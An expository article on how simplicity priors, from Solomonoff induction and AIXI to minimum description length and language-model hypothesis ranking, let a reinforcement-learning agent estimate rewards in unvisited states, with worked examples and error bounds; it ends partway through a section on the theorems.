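# Simplicity priors and the estimation of rewards in unvisited states in reinforcement learning

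## What is the problem of estimating rewards in states an agent has not visited?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from numerical rewards which decisions to make. The agent observes rewards only in the situations, or states, that it visits. To choose well, it must also estimate the rewards in states it has not visited, because otherwise it cannot tell whether to go there. The rewards it has observed do not logically determine the rest, so any estimate rests on an assumption the agent started with. One proposal, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, is to assume that rewards probably follow a pattern with a short description.

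### Agents, states and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary, which describes a loop. The environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *reward function* gives the expected reward for taking a given action in a given state, though in simple cases, including the main example below, the reward depends only on the state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

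The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *value* of a policy in a state is the discounted sum an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away adds 0.86 to the discounted sum, and one that is 17 steps away adds 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to reach rewards sooner.

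Textbooks mostly assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Theorists who drop that assumption work with the *history*, the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, define a policy as a function from histories to probabilities of the next action. An environment takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. No history ever recurs, since each is longer than the one before. If histories take the place of states, every prediction is about a state the agent has not visited before, so the problem of unvisited states is the same as the general problem of prediction.

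### Three ways to lack a reward

In the case that matters most here, the agent has never entered the state. It has not observed a reward there, but it would if it visited.

A different problem arises when the agent visits a state and earns a reward but does not see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The task and its rewards have not changed, but the agent no longer observes the rewards. Visiting the state again does not help by itself. The agent may first have to do something else, such as press a button that turns the monitoring on, and some rewards stay hidden whatever it does. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes these *unobserved* rewards from *sparse* ones, where the agent sees a reward at every step but nearly all of them are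 zero.

Sometimes the agent has no reward readings and must work from someone else's behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as inferring a reward function from an expert's recorded states and actions. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The problem is worse if the person isn't assumed to be an expert, since someone who always turns left may want what is on the left, or may want what is on the right and be bad at getting it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias toward simple explanations does not in general pick out the person's true preferences. That result concerns inference from behaviour, though it is sometimes taken to apply to simplicity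 priors in general. An agent extending real reward readings from some states to others is in a better position.

### Eight states in a row

In one example, an environment has eight states in a row, each of which gives a fixed reward of either 0 or 1 whenever the agent enters it. The agent has visited only states 1 to 5, where it received rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. What reward should it expect in state 6?

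Most people would say state 6 has a reward of 1, because the rewards have alternated so far. Listing the alternatives helps show what that answer assumes. A *reward hypothesis* is a complete assignment of rewards to states, and here there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. The five observations rule out all but 8, which begin 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and end in 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 or 111. Four of these give state 6 a reward of 1, and the other four give it 0.

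Bayes' rule is the standard way of getting from such a list to an estimate. Before it has any data, the agent gives each hypothesis a weight, the *prior* probability. When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) / P(data)

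The rewards in the row are fixed, so the multiplier is always 1 or 0. The agent rules out every hypothesis that the data contradict and scales up the weights of the rest by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. If rewards were noisy, the weights of badly fitting hypotheses would shrink gradually instead.

Now suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, 1/256 for each hypothesis, to avoid favoring any of them. Before the first observation, state 6 has a reward of 1 in half of the hypotheses, 128 of 256, so the agent estimates its reward as one half. Five observations eliminate 248 hypotheses. The remaining 8 have equal weight, and state 6 has a reward of 1 in four of them, so the estimate is still one half and the agent has learned nothing about state 6.

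With a non-uniform prior, the observed rewards can change the estimate for an unvisited state. If the strictly alternating hypothesis has ten times the weight of each of the others, the initial estimate for state 6 is 137/265, or about 0.52, and the five observations raise it to 13/17, or about 0.76. If the agent had found 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 instead, the observations would have ruled out the alternating hypothesis and the estimate would be one half.

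A prior can be lopsided in more than one way. Suppose the agent thinks that every state has the same unknown chance of giving a reward of 1, and initially considers all values of that chance equally plausible. After seeing two 1s in five states, it should estimate the probability of a 1 in state 6 as (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 3/7, or about 0.43. So the same five rewards raise the estimate for one agent and lower it for another, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

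### The no-free-lunch count

The result for the row follows from a general count. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions that assign one of k values to each of n points, when a learner has seen the values at m points. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what the learner has seen, and at any unseen point, each of the k values occurs in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them. For the row, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5, which gives the 8 completions, with each value occurring in 4 of them at any unseen point.

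This is a *no-free-lunch* theorem, a result showing that no learning method beats chance across all possible problems. It covers every method that uses only the observed data, because no such method can distinguish between functions that agree on the data. Any rule for guessing the reward in state 6 is right for four of the eight completions, and any rule for guessing the rewards in all three unvisited states is completely right for one.

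Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example in which one answer is more intuitive. A function maps each of 19 points, numbered 0 to 18, to one of 19 possible values, and a learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at point 0, although the obvious guess is that 0 maps to 0. One such function is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which maps 0 to 9.

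Sticking to a small family of functions is sound statistical advice, because a member of a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, but the advice doesn't specify which small family to use. The straight lines in this example form a family of 361 functions. Adding x³ − 4x² to each of these lines gives a family of 361 cubics, which includes the awkward function above. The cubic family's inventors built it around the three data points, but a learner could have chosen it beforehand, and the family's size would give no reason to reject that choice.

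The theorem shows that the data alone cannot justify the estimate for state 6. It does not show that all guesses about that state are equally good, because it only counts functions. Turning the count into a probability requires assuming that all functions are equally likely, which is a strong assumption and probably a bad description of the world.

### Can experience supply the missing assumption?

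The natural response is that agents can draw on past experience. If every row an agent has walked alternated, it may reasonably expect the next one to alternate too.

People use the rewards from options they have tried to judge related options they haven't. In *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman and Niv (2015) asked what value a decision maker should give to an untried option, and had students play a game about farming on other planets. In one experiment, 14 participants predicted whether crops would yield a profit. Their predictions for a new crop rose with the average reward from other crops on the same planet. In another, 15 participants chose between a changing crop and a reference crop that gave a reward half the time, and they picked new crops more often on planets where earlier crops had done well. A Bayesian model in which all the crops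 on a planet share an unknown level of fertility predicted participants' behaviour better than models that gave every new crop the same starting value.

Participants learned only part of their bias about new crops from experience. The instructions in the first experiment told them that planets differed in fertility, and the model's designers set its prior over fertility by hand. Participants also leaned toward new crops from the start, choosing them more than 40 percent of the time even where earlier crops had produced a reward on only 20 percent of trials.

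Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because learning what to assume is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Suppose the agent has walked 100 complete rows of eight states, all of them alternating, and now faces row 101. There are 256 ways to complete the sequence, one for each possible assignment of rewards in the new row. If the agent began by treating all sequences of 101 rows as equally likely, it learns nothing about the new row from the first hundred. More generally, after m of N such problems, k to the power (N − m)n sequences remain, and they divide equally among the kⁿ possible functions for the next problem.

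Evolution has shaped the biases that animals are born with, but it does not remove the need for a prior. A thought experiment shows why. In an infinite population of creatures, each is wired to compute some function on the 19 points. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive an input of 0 on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection removes creatures exactly as Bayes' rule removes hypotheses, with the initial population as the prior.

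*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) traces the philosophical version of this point to David Hume, who argued in 1748 that induction assumes the future will resemble the past and cannot establish that assumption without circularity. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that one must also choose the respects in which to expect that resemblance. Goodman's difficulty arises in the row because the estimate for state 6 depends on whether one expects the alternation or the average to continue.

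Ebtekar and colleagues nonetheless take it as fact that living things and machines often learn well. They suggest that real evolution never started from a uniform population, because molecules form simple arrangements more often than complicated ones. An agent likewise has to start by giving some reward hypotheses more weight than others.

### Why the estimate matters for action

A single visit would reveal the reward in state 6, but an agent cannot always make that visit. In offline reinforcement learning, for example, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot test its predictions about actions missing from the records. Even when visits are possible, they take time and can be dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that, to become optimal in the long run in every environment, an agent must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that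 destroy it. An agent that does not try them all must use its reward estimates to choose which unvisited states are worth visiting.

Suppose each round starts in state 5 of the row, and the agent either takes a certain reward of 0.6 or moves to state 6 and receives whatever reward is there. A greedy agent, which always takes the option with the higher expected reward, moves to state 6 if its estimate of the reward there is 0.76. If its estimate is 0.5 or 0.43, it takes the 0.6. It then gets no data about state 6, so its estimate doesn't change and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the reward in state 6 is actually 1, the agent misses out on 0.4 in every round and never discovers its mistake.

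Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study when this happens in repeated choices among options with noisy rewards. They call a false reward function a *decoy* if the option it ranks best is not truly the best but pays, on average, exactly what the function predicts. In the row, "state 6 pays 0" is a decoy because it recommends the sure payment, which is 0.6 as predicted. They prove that if a decoy exists and a greedy agent starts with one sample of each option, the agent has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on the decoy permanently. Without a decoy, greedy choice does well in the long run. For example, there is no decoy when the average rewards of two options add up to a known total, because learning about one option also reveals the other.

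An agent that plans ahead does better than a greedy one because it considers how it could use what it learns. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 per round, and multiply values by 1 − γ, as Ebtekar and Cohen do, so that a reward of 1 in every round has a value of 1. If the agent looks and finds a reward of 1, it can return every round, for a value of 1. If it finds 0, it loses one round and takes the guaranteed reward of 0.6 from then on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With an estimate of one half, looking is worth 0.77, compared with 0.6 for not looking. Looking is better whenever the estimate is above about 0.13.

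Below that threshold, the planning agent also stays away and never changes its estimate. More generally, an agent that maximises expected value under its prior may never become optimal in the true environment, even in the limit, if it believes that exploring would lose too much value. Ebtekar and Cohen attribute this general form of the problem to a 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter.

The problem is harder when the unvisited state is further away. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) describes a chain of states whose last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The agent can find out which only by reaching that state. If it chose at random, with even odds, whether to continue at each state, it would get through ten choices about once in a thousand attempts. It instead has to commit to the whole walk based on what it expects to find at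 the end.

Some algorithms assume a fixed reward for unvisited states instead of estimating it. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes R-MAX, which assumes that every state it has little experience of gives the maximum reward, and so keeps seeking out such states until it has enough experience of them. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that such optimism leaves an agent vulnerable to traps, states from which it cannot recover good prospects.

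## How does a simplicity prior turn seen rewards into estimates for unseen ones?

An agent with a simplicity prior gives more weight to reward hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A hypothesis that takes k bits to write in a language fixed in advance gets a weight of 2 to the power minus k, so each extra bit halves the weight. When the agent observes rewards, it uses Bayes' rule to remove the hypotheses they contradict and rescale the weights of the rest. Its estimate for an unvisited state is the weighted average of the rewards that the remaining hypotheses assign to that state.

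### The eight states again

In the row of eight states, the agent has received rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in states 1 to 5. Suppose hypothesis A, "1 in even states, 0 in odd ones", takes 6 bits to write in the agent's language. Hypothesis B, "as A up to state 5, then 0", takes 10 bits, and hypothesis C, "as A up to state 5, then 1", takes 11. The agent can also list the eight rewards one by one in 14 bits, using 6 to mark the description as a list and 8 for the rewards. Of the 256 possible lists, 8 fit the data.

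It is convenient to count weights in units of 2⁻¹⁴, the weight of a single list.

| Hypothesis | Bits | Weight | Reward in state 6 | Reward in state 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in even states | 6 | 256 | 1 | 0 |
| B: as A up to state 5, then 0 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| C: as A up to state 5, then 1 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| The 8 lists that fit | 14 each | 8 in total | 1 in four lists | 1 in four lists |

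The weights add up to 288. State 6 has a reward of 1 under A, C and four of the lists, so the probability of that reward is 268/288, or 93 percent. State 7 has a reward of 1 only under C and four of the lists, so the probability is 12/288, or 4 percent. With the uniform prior, both estimates stayed at one half.

The confidence about state 6 comes mostly from A being 4 bits shorter than B, rather than from the observed rewards. A, B and C fit those rewards equally well, so A has 16 times the weight of B after the five visits, just as it did before them. The rewards only ruled out alternatives such as "1 in odd states", which may be as short as A.

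A visit to state 6 would change the estimates further along the row. If the reward there is 0, A and C are ruled out, leaving B with a weight of 16 and four other lists with a weight of 1 each. The probability of a 1 in state 8 then falls from 93 percent to 10 percent. If the reward in state 6 is 1, that probability rises to 99 percent.

### Where the weights come from

If a language can express infinitely many hypotheses, an agent can't give them all the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Halving a hypothesis's weight for each bit in its description avoids this, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights then add up to at most 1.

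The rule can also be interpreted as the chance of producing a description by flipping a coin for each bit, which is 2 to the minus k for a particular k-bit description. The weights in the table count the possible 14-bit strings that begin with each description, so A has a weight of 256 because 256 strings begin with its six bits, while each list accounts for only one string.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give an example with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. In one code, the first digit separates vegetables from fruit and a second digit separates apples from oranges. Someone who treats the values of each digit as equally likely gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has a single three-valued digit, the same rule gives each item 1/3. The probabilities therefore depend on the choice of code,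 a problem discussed in a later section.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal mixture

The language for the row can describe eight rewards and nothing else. Solomonoff's proposal was to use a language that can express any pattern a computer can produce. Its descriptions are programs for a *universal machine*, a computer that can run every possible program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine output x:

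K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the machine and p ranges over programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of a thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain essentially all of its digits. For rewards, x is the rule that assigns rewards to states, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

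Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence tests rely on the same preference for simplicity. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

*Solomonoff induction* applies the weighting procedure to all programs at once. Let x be the data so far, written as a string of bits. The *universal mixture* gives x the probability

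M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to the end of a shorter program. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Dividing by M(x) has the same effect as deleting the programs that contradict x and rescaling the weights of the rest.

Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a second form of the mixture, which averages over probabilistic hypotheses ν with weights of 2^(−K(ν)). The two forms agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter find this striking because the first form starts by treating all program strings of a given length alike, while the second explicitly favours simple hypotheses. They think the agreement helps justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. But the equal treatment applies only to programs for one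 chosen machine, so the justification is no more neutral than the choice of machine.

No program can compute M exactly. One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length(p)) whenever a program p produces x. The total never decreases, and it approaches M(x). But some programs run forever without producing x, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that will produce it later, so one never knows how much is still missing from the total. A prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such totals. Either total may still grow, so the ratio at any given time may be too high or too low.

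A computable variant, Levin complexity, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This penalizes slow programs as well as long ones, and a search can stop running a program once its running time alone makes the sum too large.

### Averaging and picking the shortest

Keeping a single hypothesis takes less computation than averaging over many. Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, we choose the hypothesis that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded with its help. In the row, the second length is zero for every hypothesis that fits, so we choose A, the shortest of these. The estimates for states 6 and 7 become exactly 1 and 0, compared with 0.93 and 0.04 under the average.

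The second length matters when rewards are noisy. If each reading in the row has a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong, a reading that agrees with a hypothesis adds log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits, to this length, and one that disagrees adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent visits state 6 and reads a 0, A's length therefore grows by about 2.8 bits more than B's. A's total was 4 bits shorter before the reading, so MDL still picks A and treats the reading as an error. A second 0 in state 6 brings the extra growth to 5.6 bits, and MDL switches to B. The average would shift gradually over the same two readings.

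According to Sunehag and Hutter, a mixture is better for prediction, while a single program can serve as an explanation. The choice of method can also affect what an agent ever finds out. Suppose that in each round the agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or look in state 7, on the same terms as the earlier choice about state 6. With an estimate of 4 percent, an agent that plans ahead looks in state 7 if its discount factor is above about 0.97, because it could keep collecting a reward of 1 for a long time. With an estimate of exactly 0, looking isn't worthwhile at any discount factor.

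*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes an agent that works in this second way. It acts as if the simplest environment that fits its data were the true one, until new data refute it. In the example, only data from state 7 could refute that environment, and the agent never goes there.

### AIXI and rewards as output of the environment

The hypotheses so far have covered only rewards, as if the agent already knew everything else about the row. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s, starts without that knowledge, so its hypotheses are programs for the whole environment. A program takes the agent's actions as input and returns an observation and a reward after each action. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a machine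 that reads actions from an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the definition in one line. Its core is the universal mixture with actions added. If the agent takes the actions a₁…aₙ, the weight of receiving the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₙrₙ is

Σ 2^(−length(q)), summed over the programs q that output o₁r₁…oₙrₙ when given a₁…aₙ

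The mixture assigns no probabilities to actions, because the agent chooses them. AIXI considers every possible course of events up to a fixed number of steps ahead. Working backwards from the last step, it averages over the environment's possible responses and takes the maximum over its own actions. It then performs the first action of the best plan. Among all agents, AIXI has the highest expected reward under its prior, but it does not necessarily do best in every environment.

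AIXI therefore has no separate reward function to apply to state 6. In state 5, it uses its history of moves, positions and rewards to predict the reward that will follow if its next action is "right". In Legg and Hutter's terms, the environment implicitly defines the goal, since it determines when rewards occur. Rewards can then depend on anything in the history, so AIXI's hypotheses include programs in which state 6 gives a reward only on the first visit, or only after a detour through state 2.

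A single program describes both the rewards and the rest of the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in AIXI's sense as a combination of dynamics (how the state changes and what the agent perceives) and a reward function. A reward rule adds little to the program's length if it refers to something the program must compute anyway.

In the row, the words "up to state 5" in B and C use 3 bits to single out one state in eight. Suppose a visible wall with a door stands between states 5 and 6. Any program that predicts the agent's observations must already contain the wall's position. If "up to the wall" saves those 3 bits, B takes 7 bits and C takes 8, with weights of 128 and 64. The total weight is then 456, and the probability of a 1 in state 6 is 324/456, or 71 percent. Seeing the wall has lowered the estimate from 93 percent, even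 though the five observed rewards are the same.

No program can compute the universal mixture, so AIXI can't be computed either. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, write that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive.

### Choosing states by code length

A program in AIXI's mixture has to account for every observation, including those that have nothing to do with reward. For a robot with a camera, that means every pixel. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to drop most of this work. The agent looks for a map Φ that turns each history into one of a small number of states, and it measures how well Φ does by a cost in bits:

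Cost(Φ) = code length of the states, given the actions + code length of the rewards, given the states and actions + code length of Φ

The first two terms trade off against each other. If Φ puts all histories into one state, the states take no bits to write down, but they don't help predict rewards. If every history is its own state, no state ever recurs, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Φ may discard any part of the observations but never the rewards.

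In Hutter's example, each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it depends on the last two flips. The candidate maps remember the last 0, 1, 2 or 3 flips. Each probability the agent must estimate adds about half the logarithm of the number of relevant data points to a map's code length. For a history of 1,000 steps, his formulas give the following code lengths.

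| Flips remembered | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Remembering two flips gives the shortest description, as it should. Remembering one gives a slightly longer description than remembering none, because writing down the half of the reward it explains takes as much space as it saves. Remembering a third adds states without making the rewards any more predictable.

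Hutter takes the criterion from MDL by analogy and supports it with examples. He points out that it differs from ordinary MDL because the agent constructs the states itself, so they are not part of the data, and because someone could reconstruct the states and rewards from the code without Φ.

When Φ maps a new history to a state the agent already knows, the method uses that state's average reward as the estimate for the new history. In the row, a map that keeps only whether the position is odd or even would group state 6 with states 2 and 4, giving an estimate of 1. Like MDL, the method doesn't account for the chance that the grouping is wrong.

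If Φ maps a history to a state with no data, the code lengths provide no estimate for that state. Hutter therefore adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which the agent's model treats as reachable through any action the agent has seldom tried. R-MAX uses the same kind of optimism. In this approach, simplicity determines which situations count as alike, and a fixed bonus provides the estimate for states without data.

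### A mixture that a computer can average

Veness and colleagues still average over hypotheses, but they use a smaller set. Listing hypotheses one by one quickly becomes impossible. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that a 6 by 6 grid with just two kinds of tile has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. In one of their models, they avoid this problem by telling the agent everything except where the reward is, which leaves one hypothesis per tile.

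Veness and colleagues built an agent, MC-AIXI, that uses *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. For example, a tree might look at the last bit and, only if that is a 0, also at the one before. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds the probability of a 1 in that context. A tree's prior weight is 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a simple code for its shape. Among trees that look back at most three bits, the example tree has the code 10100, so its weight is 1/32. Observations and rewards are both strings of bits, and the agent predicts them in the same way.

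Averaging over the trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps, where D is the maximum depth. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, computes exactly the same average in about D steps per bit. MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them.

The estimates for the row can be calculated by hand with a simplified version of this mixture. Suppose the observation gives the state's number in binary, so that its last digit is 0 in even states, and suppose the tree that predicts rewards can use only that digit. There are then two possible trees, one that uses the digit and one that ignores it, each with a starting weight of one half. After b ones in n readings, a leaf predicts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(n + 1). The tree that uses the digit assigns the five observed rewards ten times the probability that the other tree does, so its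 weight rises to 10/11. For state 6, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.83, and the tree that ignores the digit does so with probability 0.42. The weighted average is 0.80 for state 6 and 0.15 for state 7.

The data matter more here than they did with A, B and C, because the trees make probabilistic predictions and the better one gains weight. A deeper tree that looks at every digit has a separate leaf for state 6. That leaf has no readings, so it predicts one half. All of the mixture's information about state 6 comes from shallower trees, in which it shares a leaf with states the agent has visited. The binary numbering helps a great deal because it encodes the distinction between odd and even in a single bit.

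Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine small problems, from a four-cell maze to a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only part of the board, and called the results encouraging. In theory, such an agent explores whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward than it gives up by exploring. But MC-AIXI can't plan far enough ahead to calculate this in practice, so the researchers made it try other actions occasionally.

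### Hypotheses written by language models

Trees and grids limit an agent to patterns that its designers thought of. Some recent work has a language model propose the hypotheses instead. In *WorldLLM* (2025), one model writes hypotheses about how an environment behaves, and another measures how well they predict what an exploring agent has recorded. The prior over hypotheses is uniform, so a short hypothesis has no advantage over a long one that fits equally well.

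Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, give shorter hypotheses more weight. They use Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles that involve no rewards or actions but pose a problem similar to estimating unseen rewards. A solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, guesses the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote six candidate rules for each puzzle in English. Barber and colleagues scored each rule by multiplying its simplicity, based on the length of its text, by the share of cells it got right in the examples. They then averaged the rules' predictions for each cell of the new grid, using the scores as weights. For comparison, they also weighted the same rules by fit alone.

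On one puzzle, the simplicity-weighted average got 64 percent of the cells right, against 48 percent for fit alone. On another, both methods got every cell right. In a third run, which used the first kind of puzzle with 20 candidate rules, the simplicity-weighted average got 60 percent and fit alone got 64 percent. Each grid has 25 cells, so the methods differed by four cells in the first run and one in the third, too few to show that either is better.

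Barber and colleagues also found that their method made less confident predictions, which they attribute to its preference for simplicity. Their measure of simplicity probably explains part of the lower confidence. Their score falls linearly from the shortest rule to the longest, while Solomonoff's weights halve with every added bit. On their scale, the row's hypotheses would score 1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.375 for C and 0 for the lists, and the probability of a 1 in state 6 would be 73 percent instead of 93.

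They acknowledge a more basic limit, that no weighting can recover a rule the language model did not propose. The universal mixture avoids this limit because it contains every computable rule, not just six.

### Simple rewards, simple environments, simple policies

A preference for simple hypotheses is easy to confuse with a preference for simple policies. Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about the environment, not to the policies that do well in it. They describe an environment with a complicated structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. The program for this environment is long, even though its reward rule is very short and every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

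Simple hypotheses lead to fairly simple policies, at least if computing time is unlimited. One way to describe the optimal policy for an environment M with complexity K(M) is to describe M and add the instruction "find the best policy for this". The instruction has a fixed length c, so the policy's complexity is at most K(M) + c. An agent that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and follows the best policy for it will therefore tend to follow simple policies, even without a separate preference for them. If finding the best policy takes too long and the agent uses a shortcut instead, the bound becomes K(M) plus the length of the shortcut. A simple optimal policy doesn't imply a simple environment, as the environment with constant rewards shows.

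The argument for the 2 to the minus k weights does not apply to policies either. It relies on probabilities adding up to 1, so that giving more to one hypothesis means giving less to others. Expected rewards have no fixed total, so when an agent discovers that one policy is better than it thought, the other policies don't become worse. A long table of instructions is the better choice if it earns more.

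There are still practical reasons to prefer simple policies. An agent that compares many policies on a few trials each is likely to choose one that did well by luck, and a penalty on complexity reduces that risk in the same way that it reduces overfitting in prediction. An agent may also be able to find good policies only if they are simple, in which case it loses little by assuming that a simple one exists.

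Neither reason helps estimate the reward in state 6. "Stay in state 5" and "move right" are both very short policies, and neither policy's length depends on whether the reward there is 1 or 0.

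## What do the theorems guarantee about unvisited states?

An agent with a simplicity prior makes a limited number of mistakes about the rewards of states it enters, even if it predicts each reward before first visiting the state. The theorems cover states it never enters only if something other than the agent's own estimates determines which states it sees, or if the designer makes further assumptions about the environment's structure.

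### At most one wrong guess per bit

Suppose the row of states is endless, and the true reward rule takes 20 bits to write in the agent's language. Before entering each new state, the agent guesses the reward, 0 or 1, that its weighted average makes more likely. It will guess wrong at most 20 times, however far it walks.

The proof starts from how the agent forms its average. The probability ξ(x) that the mixture gives to a sequence of rewards x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and no term is negative. One term belongs to the true environment μ, which has some prior weight w, also called its *prior mass*. Therefore

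ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) calls this property *dominance*. In the row, the true rule gives probability 1 to the rewards the agent actually receives, so ξ(x) never falls below w = 2⁻²⁰. The agent guesses wrong only when the mixture gave the actual reward a probability of at most one half, so each wrong guess cuts ξ(x) by at least half. A 21st wrong guess would take ξ(x) below 2⁻²⁰, so the agent can guess wrong at most 20 times.

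The true rule must be among the hypotheses, but the agent never has to identify it. Each counted guess is about a state the agent has not yet visited, so the guarantee covers unvisited states, but only those the agent later visits.

### The bound for noisy rewards

If rewards are noisy, even an agent that knows the true rule will sometimes guess wrong, so theorists compare predicted probabilities with the true ones instead of counting wrong guesses. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives the bound for an agent that chooses its own actions. Suwandi measures the gap between the true environment μ and the mixture ξ by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the expected value of log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) when x is drawn from μ. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w, so the divergence is at most log₂(1/w), however long the sequence.

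The divergence for a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences of the single predictions. For each prediction, the squared error is at most ln 2 times the divergence. Adding these up gives the central bound:

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2) × log₂(1/w)

If the true environment has a weight of 2^(-k), the right-hand side is k ln 2. For k = 20 bits, this is about 13.9 over an unlimited future.

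The squared error of a prediction is the sum of the squared differences in probability over all possible outcomes. With rewards of 0 or 1, an agent whose probability for a 1 is off by 0.5 is also off by 0.5 for a 0, so the step adds 0.25 twice, for a total of 0.5. On average, the agent can therefore be off by 0.5 or more on fewer than 28 steps, and by 0.1 or more on at most 693.

If the noise is mild, the agent still makes only a limited number of wrong guesses beyond those of an agent that knows the rule. Suppose each reading in the row has a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example. Leike proves a bound that applies when the true probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from one half. Here that distance is 3/8, so the agent's expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most 13.9 divided by 3/8, or about 37. If the true probabilities can be arbitrarily close to one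 half, this number may keep growing, roughly with the square root of the number of mistakes the informed agent makes.

Neither bound limits when the errors occur. Leike points out that the universal mixture approaches certainty more slowly than any computable rate. Hypotheses like "as before until state n, then the opposite" help explain why. They are short whenever n is easy to describe, so an agent that has visited 999,999 states without a surprise should still have more doubt about state 1,000,000 than about most states nearby.

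### Why states the agent never enters drop out

For an acting agent, the total in the central bound is a weighted sum over every history h and every action a that could follow it:

Σ P(the agent reaches h and takes a) × (squared error of the prediction after h and a)

If the agent never takes a certain action in a certain situation, the first factor is zero, so the total is unaffected no matter how wrong the prediction is.

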